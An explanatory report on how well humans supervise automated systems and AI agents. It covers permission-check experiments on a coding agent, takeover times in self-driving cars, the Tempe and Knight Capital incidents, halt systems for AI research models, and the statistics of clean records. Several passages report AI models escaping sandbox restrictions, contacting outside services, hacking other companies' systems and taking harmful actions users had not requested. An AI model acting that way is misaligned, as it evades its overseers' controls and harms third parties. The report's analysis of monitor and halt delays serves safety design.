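With 1,053 testers, the 95% confidence interval for the overall human catch rate is about 12% to 16%. The 5% figure is less certain because Anthropic does not say how many testers had seen 50 requests. Testers who got that far may also have tended to approve requests quickly.

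The experiment has other limits. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the outcome, since it tested its own product and published the result to justify making the automated check the default. The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose, so they may have been less careful than a developer protecting a company's database. But they also knew they were in a study, which may have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic does not say how often the check blocked safe commands, which matters because a check that blocked everything would catch every dangerous command.

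Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the check with artificial examples of harmful behaviour, and the check's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. The programmer Simon Willison agrees that the check is better than asking people to approve every few steps, but points out that it still let 11% of the dangerous commands through. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

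Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. An AI model graded the sessions. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

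### Single commands and whole plans

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's requests to take a single action but reject 39% of the plans it presents before starting work. This suggests that how closely supervisors look depends on what they are reviewing. A plan describes what the agent is trying to do, which the user knows something about, while a single command may make sense only to someone who has followed the earlier steps.

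The two rates don't measure how well people catch errors, however. Anthropic acknowledges that most single commands are probably safe, so approving nearly all of them could be correct. Users may also reject a plan because they changed their minds or prefer another method. To find out whether people notice more errors in plans than in commands, researchers would have to plant errors in plans, as Anthropic did with commands.

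Many users avoid individual approvals. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests, and 62% of users have at some point used that mode or told Claude Code not to ask again about running commands. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) argues that if approval is a formality, an agent has more autonomy in practice than company policy states. It recommends measuring how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal, and checking the quality of a sample of their reviews.

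Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) gives figures for the change in supervision that the Singapore report describes. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and people with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from about 5% of turns to about 9%, where a turn is the stretch of work between a user's message and the agent's next stop.

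Anthropic, like Bengio and colleagues, thinks that oversight is changing form. This is plausible, since users who approve every step can reject a bad one without interrupting the agent. But experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more corrections, and people who had trouble with the agent may have stopped using it before they reached 750 sessions. An interruption also doesn't always mean that the user caught an error. Users interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of cases), while 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

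In *SWE-chat* (2026), an outside study of real coding sessions, users interrupted Claude Code in 3.5–5.2% of turns. They objected more often after a turn had finished, by asking for corrections.

### Why a better system gets less from its reviewer

Supervisors can contribute less as a system improves, even if they work just as long. The table illustrates this by combining invented error rates with the catch rates from the start and end of the testers' sessions.

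| | New system | Mature system |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 5% | 0.5% |
| Catch rate | 17% | 5% |
| Errors caught per 10,000 decisions | 85 | 2.5 |
| Errors missed per 10,000 decisions | 415 | 47.5 |
| Decisions reviewed for each error caught | 118 | 4,000 |

The reviewer catches 85 errors per 10,000 decisions at first and 2.5 later, a 34-fold drop. Most of this comes from the tenfold fall in the error rate. Even if the catch rate had stayed at 17%, the reviewer would catch only 8.5 errors per 10,000 decisions. At ten seconds per decision, the reviewer needs about 20 minutes to catch one error with the new system and 11 hours with the mature one.

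The mature system is still much safer, with about one-ninth as many missed errors. Spending 11 hours on review to prevent an error is worthwhile if the error would delete a hospital's records, but not if it is a formatting mistake. The figures also assume that people become less attentive when errors are rare. In the experiment, the testers' catch rate fell within a session, while the software stayed the same.

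### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Of the ways to help supervisors notice errors, planting known errors in their work has the best experimental support. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had 102 students look for a letter T among similar shapes. The T appeared in 10% of the displays. When the researchers added 50 displays that always contained a T, and gave feedback on each, the students found more of the other Ts, with few false alarms. Spreading the added displays through the session worked as well as a single burst that mixed displays with and without a T.

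When students searched for both a T and an O, they improved more on whichever letter appeared more often in the planted displays. A later experiment suggested that planted targets help mainly by making targets seem more common, not through feedback. A company that plants only wrong dosages may therefore not make its reviewers better at noticing wrong patients.

Airport software already inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images of real luggage and tells screeners at once whether they spotted them. *Agent Reliability Profiles* proposes something similar for AI agents, in which reviewers receive wrong proposals that the system would block even if they approved them. But planted cases may do no better than a second reviewer. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not raise the share of cancers detected above the level that two readers achieved.

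Planted errors also let a company measure the catch rate and estimate how many real errors its supervisors miss. Suppose a reviewer catches 20 of 100 planted errors, a catch rate of 20%, and also finds eight real ones. The estimated number of real errors is 8 / 0.2 = 40, so about 32 got through. With only 100 planted errors, the true catch rate could be from 13% to 29%, which puts the total between about 28 and 60. That range doesn't account for chance in how many real errors the reviewer found. The estimate also assumes that the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones.

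Breaks and rotation work in the laboratory. Mackworth's participants recovered after half an hour's rest, and Klein and Feltmate describe an experiment in which 30-second interruptions every five minutes greatly reduced the decline. But the studies of mammograms and baggage screening suggest that compulsory breaks add little when professionals control their own pace. A break is more likely to help a safety driver, or someone answering permission requests as they arrive.

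Reviewers can also record their own judgement before seeing the AI's answer. The EDPS recommends this for non-urgent decisions because it can reduce automation bias and reveal when people simply follow the machine. Independent reading by two experts, as in English breast screening, has the same aim, but Becker and colleagues report mixed laboratory results on whether a second reader reduces misses of rare targets. Judging independently also means doing the whole task again, which loses much of the time saved by using AI, so it may be most practical for a sample of decisions.

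People approved 97% of actions but rejected 39% of plans. Asking them to make fewer, larger decisions is a reasonable response, but neither figure proves that it works. A sound plan can still lead to a bad action. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, which may make them less likely to check its actions.

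Automated first checks have the strongest direct evidence for AI agents, although most of it comes from Anthropic. They can also reduce the problem of rare errors by selecting what people review. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 50 are dangerous, and a check flags 89% of the dangerous ones and 2% of the safe ones. A person who reviews only the flagged actions sees about 244, of which about 18% are dangerous, compared with 0.5% of all 10,000. The check would miss five or six dangerous actions, so people would still need to review a random sample of unflagged actions.

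Becker and colleagues list experiments in which simpler remedies did not solve the problem of rare targets. These remedies made people wait before answering, showed them which parts of an image they had not looked at, or split each image into two halves. A product that makes users wait a few seconds before they can approve an action may therefore slow them down without making them more attentive. The EDPS cites evidence that seeing a system's failures during training can reduce automation bias. Such training may be more useful than general warnings to be careful.

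### What people still contribute, and how they lose skill

People catch few errors in some settings but most of them in others. In the English study, screening found 8,761 cancers, and doctors diagnosed another 2,046 over the next three years, after symptoms appeared. Two experts examined each woman's mammograms. If all of the later cancers had been visible at screening, the two experts together caught about 81% of cancers, even though only 1% of women had one. These reviewers were specialists who examined mammograms as a separate task, whereas Claude Code's users answer permission requests while trying to get something else done.

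People also know things that an automated check may not. A user who asked for a small repair can see that the agent has started to rebuild the whole program, even if none of its commands is dangerous. Many of the objections and rejected plans in real use probably concern mistakes of this kind. In Anthropic's experiment, testers stopped six commands that the automated check had missed, and stopping even one could matter a great deal if it would have deleted important data.

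Supervisors can lose this knowledge if they stop doing the work themselves. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation leaves people to handle the situations the machine cannot, but gives them less practice at doing so. The EDPS gives the example of Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after the autopilot disconnected. The pilots had too little training in flying by hand in such conditions, and all 228 people on board died.

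Mitchell and colleagues argue that AI agents weaken the skills people need to supervise them. They cite studies in which prolonged use of AI weakened critical thinking, pattern recognition and the ability to catch mistakes, and they warn that people who learn a job with AI may never acquire the skills needed to check it. Theirs is a position paper that draws on several fields, and some of its evidence is indirect. For example, one study found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, which doesn't show how well they would supervise one.

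The loss of skill matters most in a long deployment, because a supervisor who was competent in the first month may be less so in the third year. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that organisations rotate supervisors and have them keep practising the work itself. Organisations could plant errors to test whether these measures are necessary. If supervisors' catch rate falls during each shift but recovers by the next morning, they probably need more rest. If it is lower every morning than it was a year earlier, they may be losing the skill to recognise errors.

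## Whether a supervisor can act in time

After noticing an error, the supervisor must understand what is going wrong, decide what to do and act. The system must then reach a safe state, in which it can stop without causing further harm. A car reaches a safe state when it is parked off the road. A share-trading program reaches one when it has stopped trading and its owner no longer holds shares it bought by mistake.

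All of these steps have to fit into the time before the harm occurs. *Adaptive neuro-fuzzy risk index for safe and interpretable lane-change decisions* (2026), a paper on cars that drive themselves but hand control back to the driver in difficult situations, expresses this condition in two formulas:

time needed = time to react + time to take the controls + time to steady the car

time available = (distance to the hazard − safety margin) / speed

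If the driver needs more time than is available, the system in the paper gives a stronger warning and brakes or steers away by itself.

At 50 km/h a car covers 13.9 metres a second, so a driver who needs 2.5 seconds to respond travels about 35 metres before the car begins to slow. Suppose a broken-down van blocks the lane 60 metres ahead. The driver has 25 metres left to brake, and hard braking stops the car in about 14. If the driver needs 3.5 seconds to respond, only 11 metres are left, and the car hits the van at about 21 km/h. In both cases the driver notices the van and chooses the right response, so the extra second alone causes the crash.

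### Stepping in before, during or after an action

How much time a supervisor has depends heavily on when they step in. A system that needs approval before acting waits for the decision, but one that is already acting continues while the supervisor decides. After the action, the supervisor can reverse its effects only until they become permanent. A bank transfer may be reversible for a day, but once an agent has emailed a patient's file to a stranger, the disclosure can't be undone.

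Software can sometimes wait for a supervisor's decision before it acts, so the supervisor doesn't have to intervene during the action. OpenAI describes a monitor that can pause an agent in the middle of a session and ask the user how to proceed. The user can take as long as necessary, because the agent does nothing until it has an answer. A car at speed cannot wait like this, so researchers have studied the time limit most closely in driving.

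### How quickly drivers take over

Takeover time is the time between a need to intervene and a person's effective control of the system. Researchers usually measure it in a driving simulator, from the car's request to take over until the driver first brakes or steers. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) collected 520 average takeover times from 129 studies. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reports a mean of 2.72 seconds for a set of 520 averages, which ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. It also calculates a mean of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers that four vehicle manufacturers reported. The manufacturers' drivers may have been watching for trouble more closely than volunteers in a simulator.

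Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took over sooner when the situation was urgent and when the car alerted them with a sound or vibration. Holding a device or looking away from the road slowed them down, while age made no consistent difference. Drivers who had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment were faster. Drivers of a reliable car get little of this practice, so they could take longer to take over as the system improves.

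Averages can mislead a designer because a few drivers take much longer than the rest. In the studies that reported both figures, the mean takeover time was 1.123 times the median. If takeover times follow a lognormal distribution, as human response times often do, that ratio and a mean of 2.72 seconds imply that one driver in 20 needs more than about 5.3 seconds. At 50 km/h, the car would travel 74 metres before that driver responded, about twice as far as with an average driver.

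Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, asked 26 drivers to take control when prompted, with no emergency, after either watching the system or reading a newspaper. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds in simulated driving at 70 mph, according to Eureka Magazine's *Takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*. A car at that speed covers about 60 metres in 1.9 seconds and 800 metres in 25.7. Drivers who had been reading were slower and varied more. The slowest times probably reflect choice as well as ability, since nobody was in danger, but Eriksson and Stanton concluded that designers should plan for the whole range of drivers, not just the average one.

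Earlier warnings help up to a point. Zhang and colleagues cite one review that judged less than 7 seconds of warning too short for a fully distracted driver and another that found 10 seconds adequate. Liang and colleagues conclude that very early warnings can make takeovers worse again, partly because drivers may treat them as false alarms. They recommend that the car predict how long each driver will need and add a buffer.

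Some real cars have given far less warning than that. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025) tested two cars in situations beyond the limits of their steering systems. On average, one car warned the driver to take over 0.56 seconds before it left its lane, and the other 0.47 seconds before. The fastest average driver response time in the literature is 0.69 seconds, so even a driver that fast would have had to notice the problem before the warning to keep either car in its lane.

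### Regaining full control

A driver may touch the brake or the wheel before regaining full control of the car. Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) found in *Transition to manual* that drivers in a simulator took around 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering after the automation switched off. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 500 metres in that time.

In a study described in *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2024), some drivers managed to brake but could do nothing else to avoid a collision. The paper also cites researchers who found that drivers could hardly ever regain stable control in certain situations, and who recommended that the car stop by itself without asking the driver. Martens and Zhang pointed out in their 2020 lecture, *Transition from automated to manual driving*, that the 2019 analysis measured how fast people took over and not how well. They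 added that the participants knew they were in an experiment, and that averages hide the unusually slow takeovers that lead to collisions.

### The Tempe crash

In the Uber crash described earlier, on the night of 18 March 2018, a test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo with Uber's own driving system and a safety driver at the wheel. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the US National Transportation Safety Board (2019) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and a video of the driver.

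| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The car's radar detected Herzberg, and the system classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification switched between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | The system classified her as a bicycle |
| 1.2 | The system recognised the danger, but its design suppressed braking for one second |
| About 1 | The driver looked up at the road |
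| 0.2 | The suppression ended, a warning sounded and the car began a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The driver took hold of the steering |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and the driver braked less than a second later. The system had detected her from more than 100 metres away, far enough for the car to stop comfortably. But each time it changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was crossing the road. Its designers had also made no provision for people crossing the road outside a pedestrian crossing.

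Uber had added the one-second suppression to avoid braking suddenly for false alarms. During that second, the system checked the hazard and looked for another path, and the driver could take over. Hard braking from the start of that second would have cut the impact speed to under 20 mph, by a rough calculation from the car's speed and distance. Uber had also disabled Volvo's automatic emergency braking whenever its own system was driving, because their radars could interfere with each other. When Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with its automatic braking on, the car avoided Herzberg in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three.

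The design therefore relied on the driver to brake in an emergency, but she had been looking towards the centre console, where she had her phone, for about a third of the time the car was moving. She took the wheel about a second after looking up, much faster than the 2.72-second average, but she had looked up too late for anyone to react in time.

The Safety Board judged that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It named the driver's distraction as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for assessing risk poorly, supervising its safety drivers ineffectively and doing too little about their complacency. Five months before the crash, Uber cut the number of people in each car from two to one, and it rarely reviewed the videos that would have shown drivers using their phones. After the crash, Uber put a second person back in the car, kept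 Volvo's emergency braking switched on and removed the one-second suppression.

### Knight Capital

Seconds matter less in an office than on a road, but supervisors there can still fail to act in time. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a large US trading firm, could not stop a faulty program for 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million, according to a 2013 US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) order against the firm.

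Knight had been installing new trading code on eight servers. A technician missed one of them, and nobody checked the work. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. When the market opened at 9:30, orders carrying this setting started Power Peg on the missed server. In 2005 Knight had moved the code that stopped Power Peg when an order was complete, and it had not tested the function since, so Power Peg kept sending orders. From 212 customer orders, the server made more than four million trades in 154 stocks, leaving Knight with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without owning.

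Staff had a chance to notice the fault before any trading took place. From about 8:01, an internal system sent them 97 emails that mentioned the router and contained the words "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

Knight had no written procedure for such an incident, so once trading began, its technicians struggled to find the cause while the program kept sending orders. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Incoming orders then started Power Peg on those servers too, which increased the losses.

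Knight could have avoided most of this without relying on a supervisor to react quickly. The account where the unwanted shares accumulated had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could stop trading. The positions reached $6.65 billion in 45 minutes, an average of about $2.5 million a second. At that pace, an automatic block at $2 million would have stopped the program in the first second, before anyone could have read an alert.

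Stopping the program did not put Knight in a safe state either, because the firm still held billions of dollars in unwanted positions and had to get rid of them at a loss.

### Stopping an AI agent

Software agents can also act faster than a person can follow. OpenAI's *Control Room* (November 2026) describes a halt system for the AI models in the company's research work, and states that it stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. An agent that takes one action every two seconds could complete about 17 more actions in that time.

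OpenAI gives each research job an identification number, and the software that runs the model checks the number before producing any output. When a person or an automated monitor orders a halt, the system refuses all further requests from that job. The halt can take up to 35 seconds to take effect because the software stores recent permissions for a short time to cope with the volume of requests, according to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026). If the system itself fails, it blocks all output. The system covers OpenAI's internal research, and the company uses other controls for models that customers use. Blocking a model's output may not stop a program that the model has already started.

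The 35 seconds begin only when the halt system receives the order, and the steps before that can take much longer. In September 2026, a research model found a gap in its test environment's internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* reports that a monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later. The run did not stop automatically as it should have, and staff, unsure whether it should stop, shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later. The table shows what an agent could do in each interval if it acted every two seconds.

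| Interval | Time | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| Before the monitor's alert | 15 minutes | 450 |
| Before a person began the review | 3 minutes | 90 |
| Before staff shut the run down | 2.5 hours | 4,500 |
| Under the new system, after a halt order | 35 seconds | 17 |

The new system addresses the longest delay if someone gives the order. If the monitor had sent the order itself after 15 minutes, the agent would have taken about 467 actions, nearly all of them before the alert. Reducing the 35 seconds to zero, as OpenAI hopes to do, would prevent only 17 of them.

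A company can speed up the decision to stop a system by making a halt the default. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI would stop a flagged process unless staff could confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. Under this rule, staff who are unsure no longer have to justify a halt. But a process that acts every two seconds could still take about 900 actions in that half hour.

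OpenAI has also stopped whole programmes of work. In July 2026 its models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. OpenAI then paused using its frontier models in research clusters for runs that could execute code. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the largest planned training runs stayed on hold after the two-week pause, while smaller ones continued. After the September incident the company paused work involving tools for its most capable models, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. Training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

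These pauses show that a developer can stop even expensive work, but training is easy to stop safely. A developer loses money and time by delaying a training run, whereas a hospital or payment network may depend on a deployed system from minute to minute.

### Limits that do not depend on reaction speed

Suppose an agent pays supplier invoices of $500 each, one every two seconds, and starts paying a fraudster. A supervisor takes ten minutes to notice and order a halt, which takes effect 35 seconds later. The agent makes about 317 wrong payments, worth $158,500. If the halt took effect as soon as it was ordered, the loss would be $8,500 smaller.

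A daily limit of $5,000 would cap the loss at that amount even if nobody noticed until evening. Alternatively, the company could hold every payment to a new recipient for an hour. The supervisor would then have time to cancel all 317 while the agent continued with other work.

Making an action reversible also gives the supervisor more time. If an agent deletes files from a system that keeps old versions for 30 days, the supervisor has 30 days to notice. Engineers can often make actions reversible by having the agent work on a copy or write drafts for a person to send. Developers can then reserve advance approval for actions that nobody can undo. Singapore's regulator recommends advance approval for such actions, among other uses.

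OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a comparable approach to research models. OpenAI trains its frontier models without live internet access, isolates them from the surrounding computers, and uses several layers of protection so that one failure need not lead to harm. The main advantage of such restrictions is that they apply from the first action, while a monitor can respond only after it sees something go wrong.

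Restrictions can block legitimate work. A spending limit low enough to stop a fraud may also stop an urgent order, and people tend to raise limits that get in their way. An agent can also do harm without crossing any limit, for example by making hundreds of small changes that each look harmless. Once an agent has published a secret, no one can take it back, even by deleting the post within seconds. Reacting quickly still matters for harm like this, but it cannot replace a limit that would have prevented the harm.

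### When stopping causes harm

When a self-driving car cannot continue, it should come to a stop in what engineers call a "minimal risk condition". This condition can still involve some risk, and moving to reach it can be worse than staying still. In San Francisco in October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit her and stopped. The robotaxi's software misclassified the impact as a side collision, and the car began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise recalled 950 cars the next month to change the software.

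Stopping can also harm people who were not in danger. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars came to many dead traffic lights. By the company's account, the cars could treat these as four-way stops but sometimes requested confirmation from remote staff first. This arrangement worked when one car needed help, but the power cut led so many cars to request it at once that a backlog formed, and stationary cars added to the congestion.

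A pilot who disconnects a faulty autopilot still has to fly the aircraft, and may have no equivalent of pulling a car over. A nurse cannot simply stop an infusion pump that is keeping a patient's blood pressure up. An AI agent stopped halfway through moving customer records can leave some records in both databases and others in neither.

Database engineers reduce that last problem by grouping changes so that all of them take effect or none do. For other systems, designers have to decide in advance what should happen after a halt, such as a second pump taking over or a pilot taking control of a stable aircraft. OpenAI's rule of blocking all output when its halt system fails is sensible for research, but in a hospital it could cut off every patient who depends on the system.

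### Operators who are somewhere else

Companies can give one person responsibility for several vehicles by moving the supervisor to a remote office. The remote operator has to understand the scene from cameras and other sensors, without feeling the vehicle move or being able to look around freely. An operator who joins after a request for help also does not know what happened before it.

Federal crash reports show that these handovers can cause crashes. In the two Tesla cases from Austin described earlier, remote operators drove robotaxis into a metal fence and a construction barricade. In the fence crash, a monitor inside the car had asked for help, so the person who could see the surroundings directly was not the one driving.

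Transmission delay alone is unlikely to explain the barricade crash. The car was moving at about 9 mph (four metres a second), so even a delay of 0.3 seconds would have added only a little over a metre to the takeover distance. The operator may have misjudged the car's position or failed to see the barricade clearly. At 50 km/h the same delay would add four metres, which is one reason remote driving is more practical at low speeds.

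Motorhead found five Tesla crashes in the federal reports that happened while a remote operator was driving. Tesla has not published how many miles its remote operators drive, so this count doesn't give a failure rate. Some of those miles may also have been difficult ones that the software had failed to handle. Waymo avoids part of the problem by having its remote staff respond to requests from the car while its software keeps control of the steering and brakes. A slow response then delays the car instead of leaving it without an attentive driver, though such delays caused problems during the San Francisco power cut. California has begun to regulate remote operators specifically.

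### Who takes the blame

When an intervention comes too late, people usually ask why the person nearest the system did not act sooner. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that this can put responsibility on someone who had little control over what happened. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, a human operator absorbs the moral and legal blame, which protects "the integrity of the technological system" and the people who built it.

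One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Operators made the serious mistake of reducing the flow of emergency cooling water because a control panel that other people had designed misled them about the state of the reactor. A light in the control room appeared to show that a valve had closed, but it showed only that the valve had received the signal to close.

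The Tempe prosecution fits the pattern Elish describes. In 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber as a company. A grand jury charged the safety driver with negligent homicide the next year. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. No one from the company faced charges for removing the second operator, disabling the emergency braking or adding the one-second delay.

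The case does not fit Elish's idea perfectly, because the driver had more control than the idea assumes. Her brakes worked, Uber prohibited phone use at the wheel, and according to the Safety Board she would probably have had enough time to brake if she had been watching. But her failure to keep watching was foreseeable, because research from Mackworth onward has found that attention fades during monotonous monitoring. Uber also knew how to check whether its drivers were paying attention. Both she and the company could have prevented the crash, but only she faced a criminal penalty.

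Some people argue that a named person must still be accountable, even at the risk of blaming the wrong one. If no particular person answers for a system, everyone involved can blame somebody else, and victims may have no one to hold responsible. A person who expects to answer for an outcome also has a reason to refuse an unsafe deployment. Article 26 of the EU's AI Act accordingly requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

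This reply is compatible with Elish's argument if the accountable person has real power over the risk. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, require that someone involved in designing or operating a system understands what it can do and accepts moral responsibility for its effects. That person need not be the operator. US market rules similarly require the chief executives of trading firms to certify each year that their firm's risk controls meet the legal requirements. The SEC found fault with Knight's certification and fined the firm $12 million.

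To check whether it has named the right person as responsible, a company can ask what that person could have changed before the incident. A safety driver can only watch and brake. In Tempe, the executive who approved testing with one person per car could have restored the second operator or kept the emergency braking on months before the crash that killed Herzberg.

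## How much error-free operation justifies less supervision

The last of the four claims behind early supervision is that people can supervise a system less once its record is good enough. A run without failures is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems, because an unreliable system will often get through a short run by luck. The record also contains only the errors that somebody noticed.

### The rule of three

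If a system fails in a share p of cases, and the cases are independent, the chance of n cases in a row without a failure is (1 − p)^n. At a failure rate of 5%, ten cases in a row without a failure would happen 60% of the time, so such a run is weak evidence that the system fails less often than that. A hundred in a row would happen only 0.6% of the time, which makes a failure rate of 5% hard to believe.

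By convention, statisticians rule out any failure rate that would produce such a clean run less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they cannot rule out is the 95% upper limit:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small values of p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if a system handles n cases without a failure, the upper 95% confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. After 250 cases without a failure, the limit is 1.2%, and after 1,250 it is 0.24%. When regulators ask for a certain number of cases or miles, as those in Utah and California do, that number determines the failure rate they can rule out.

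Surgeons use the same rule. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995, *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*) recommend it to doctors reading reports of operations with no complications, when the sample is larger than 30 patients. By this rule, a surgeon who has done 50 operations without any serious complications could still have a true complication rate of up to 6%.

If some cases fail, the 3 in the formula becomes a larger number, which comes from the Poisson distribution.

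| Failures seen | Upper limit | After 250 cases | After 1,250 cases | Cases needed for a limit of 1.2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 1.2% | 0.24% | 250 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 1.9% | 0.38% | 395 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 2.5% | 0.50% | 525 |
| 3 | 7.8/n | 3.1% | 0.62% | 646 |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 4.2% | 0.84% | 876 |

One failure does not disqualify a system, but it means collecting about 145 more clean cases to support the same claim.

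The upper limit is not the most likely failure rate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that relying on upper limits out of caution can lead to bad decisions. For example, a new system with 250 clean cases and an old one with 100 failures in 10,000 cases both have an upper limit of about 1.2%. But the old system's failure rate is close to 1%, and the new one's is probably lower. If every rate was equally plausible beforehand, the best estimate for the new system is 1/252, or 0.4%. Another common neutral assumption gives 0.2%. The paper recommends using everything known about a system, such as how similar systems have performed, and reporting the full range of uncertainty.

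### Clean records that happen by luck

A car that crashes once every 50,000 miles on average has a 37% chance of completing a 50,000-mile test without a crash, because the chance of no crashes when one is expected is e^(−1). Tesla's supervised robotaxis in Austin crashed at about this rate, once every 57,000 miles. The chance of a clean test falls to 14% over 100,000 miles and 5% over 150,000. The rule of three is based on this 5% chance at three times the average distance between crashes.

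If ten companies each tested such a car for 50,000 miles, three or four would probably have a clean record to announce. Anyone who saw only those announcements would think the cars much safer than they are.

A company can give itself the same advantage by checking its own record repeatedly. Suppose a system fails in 1.2% of cases, and its owner will remove supervision the first time it completes 250 cases in a row without a failure. Any one set of 250 cases has a 5% chance of containing no failures. But if the owner checks after every case, the chance of finding such a run in the first 2,500 cases is about 80%. Even if the owner checks only ten separate blocks of 250, there is a 39% chance that at least one has no failures.

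To avoid this, the company can decide in advance when to check and require stronger evidence at each check. With ten planned checks, it could allow a 0.5% chance of a wrong conclusion at each one instead of 5%, which keeps the total chance below 5%. The 3 in the rule of three then becomes 5.3, and the system needs about 440 clean cases in a block instead of 250.

### Harms too rare to test for

The number of cases required grows in proportion to the harm's rarity. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they were as safe as human drivers. They used the US average for 2013, when 1.09 people died for every 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, a fleet would need about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

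A fleet that drove that far would probably have some deaths, so Kalra and Paddock also worked out the distances for cars that do fail.

| Aim, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a rate no higher than this, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Measure the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
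| Show a rate 20% below that of human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Measuring a failure rate to within 20% takes about 96 failures. At the death rate for human driving, cars would have to travel 8.8 billion miles to reach 96 deaths. The last row assumes that if the cars really are 20% safer, the test has an 80% chance of showing it. Showing that cars are 5% safer would take 215 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety before release by test-driving alone.

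Larger improvements in more common harms are easier to show, as Waymo has since done. Its 271 million driverless miles are close to the 275 million in the table, though they include failures. Its cars had three crashes with a serious injury or a death, and the upper limit for that count, 7.8, is less than a seventh of the 58 expected from human drivers. The evidence on deaths alone is much weaker. Human drivers would have caused about three deaths over that distance at the 2013 average, so one or two deaths in crashes involving Waymo's cars would prove little. Waymo collected these miles after it had removed the drivers, so they could not have informed that decision. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance.

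Other systems face stricter requirements. For civil aircraft, a common requirement was fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked whether anyone could show that software met such a requirement. They started from an observer with no prior knowledge of the program. After t₀ hours without a failure, that observer should put the chance of surviving another t hours at:

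t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 clean hours, the chance of another 1,000 is 50%, and the chance of another 10,000 is 9%. For an even chance of a billion more hours without failure, an observer would need to have already seen a billion, which would take one system about 114,000 years. Running many copies at once shortens the wait, but the total number of hours needed stays the same.

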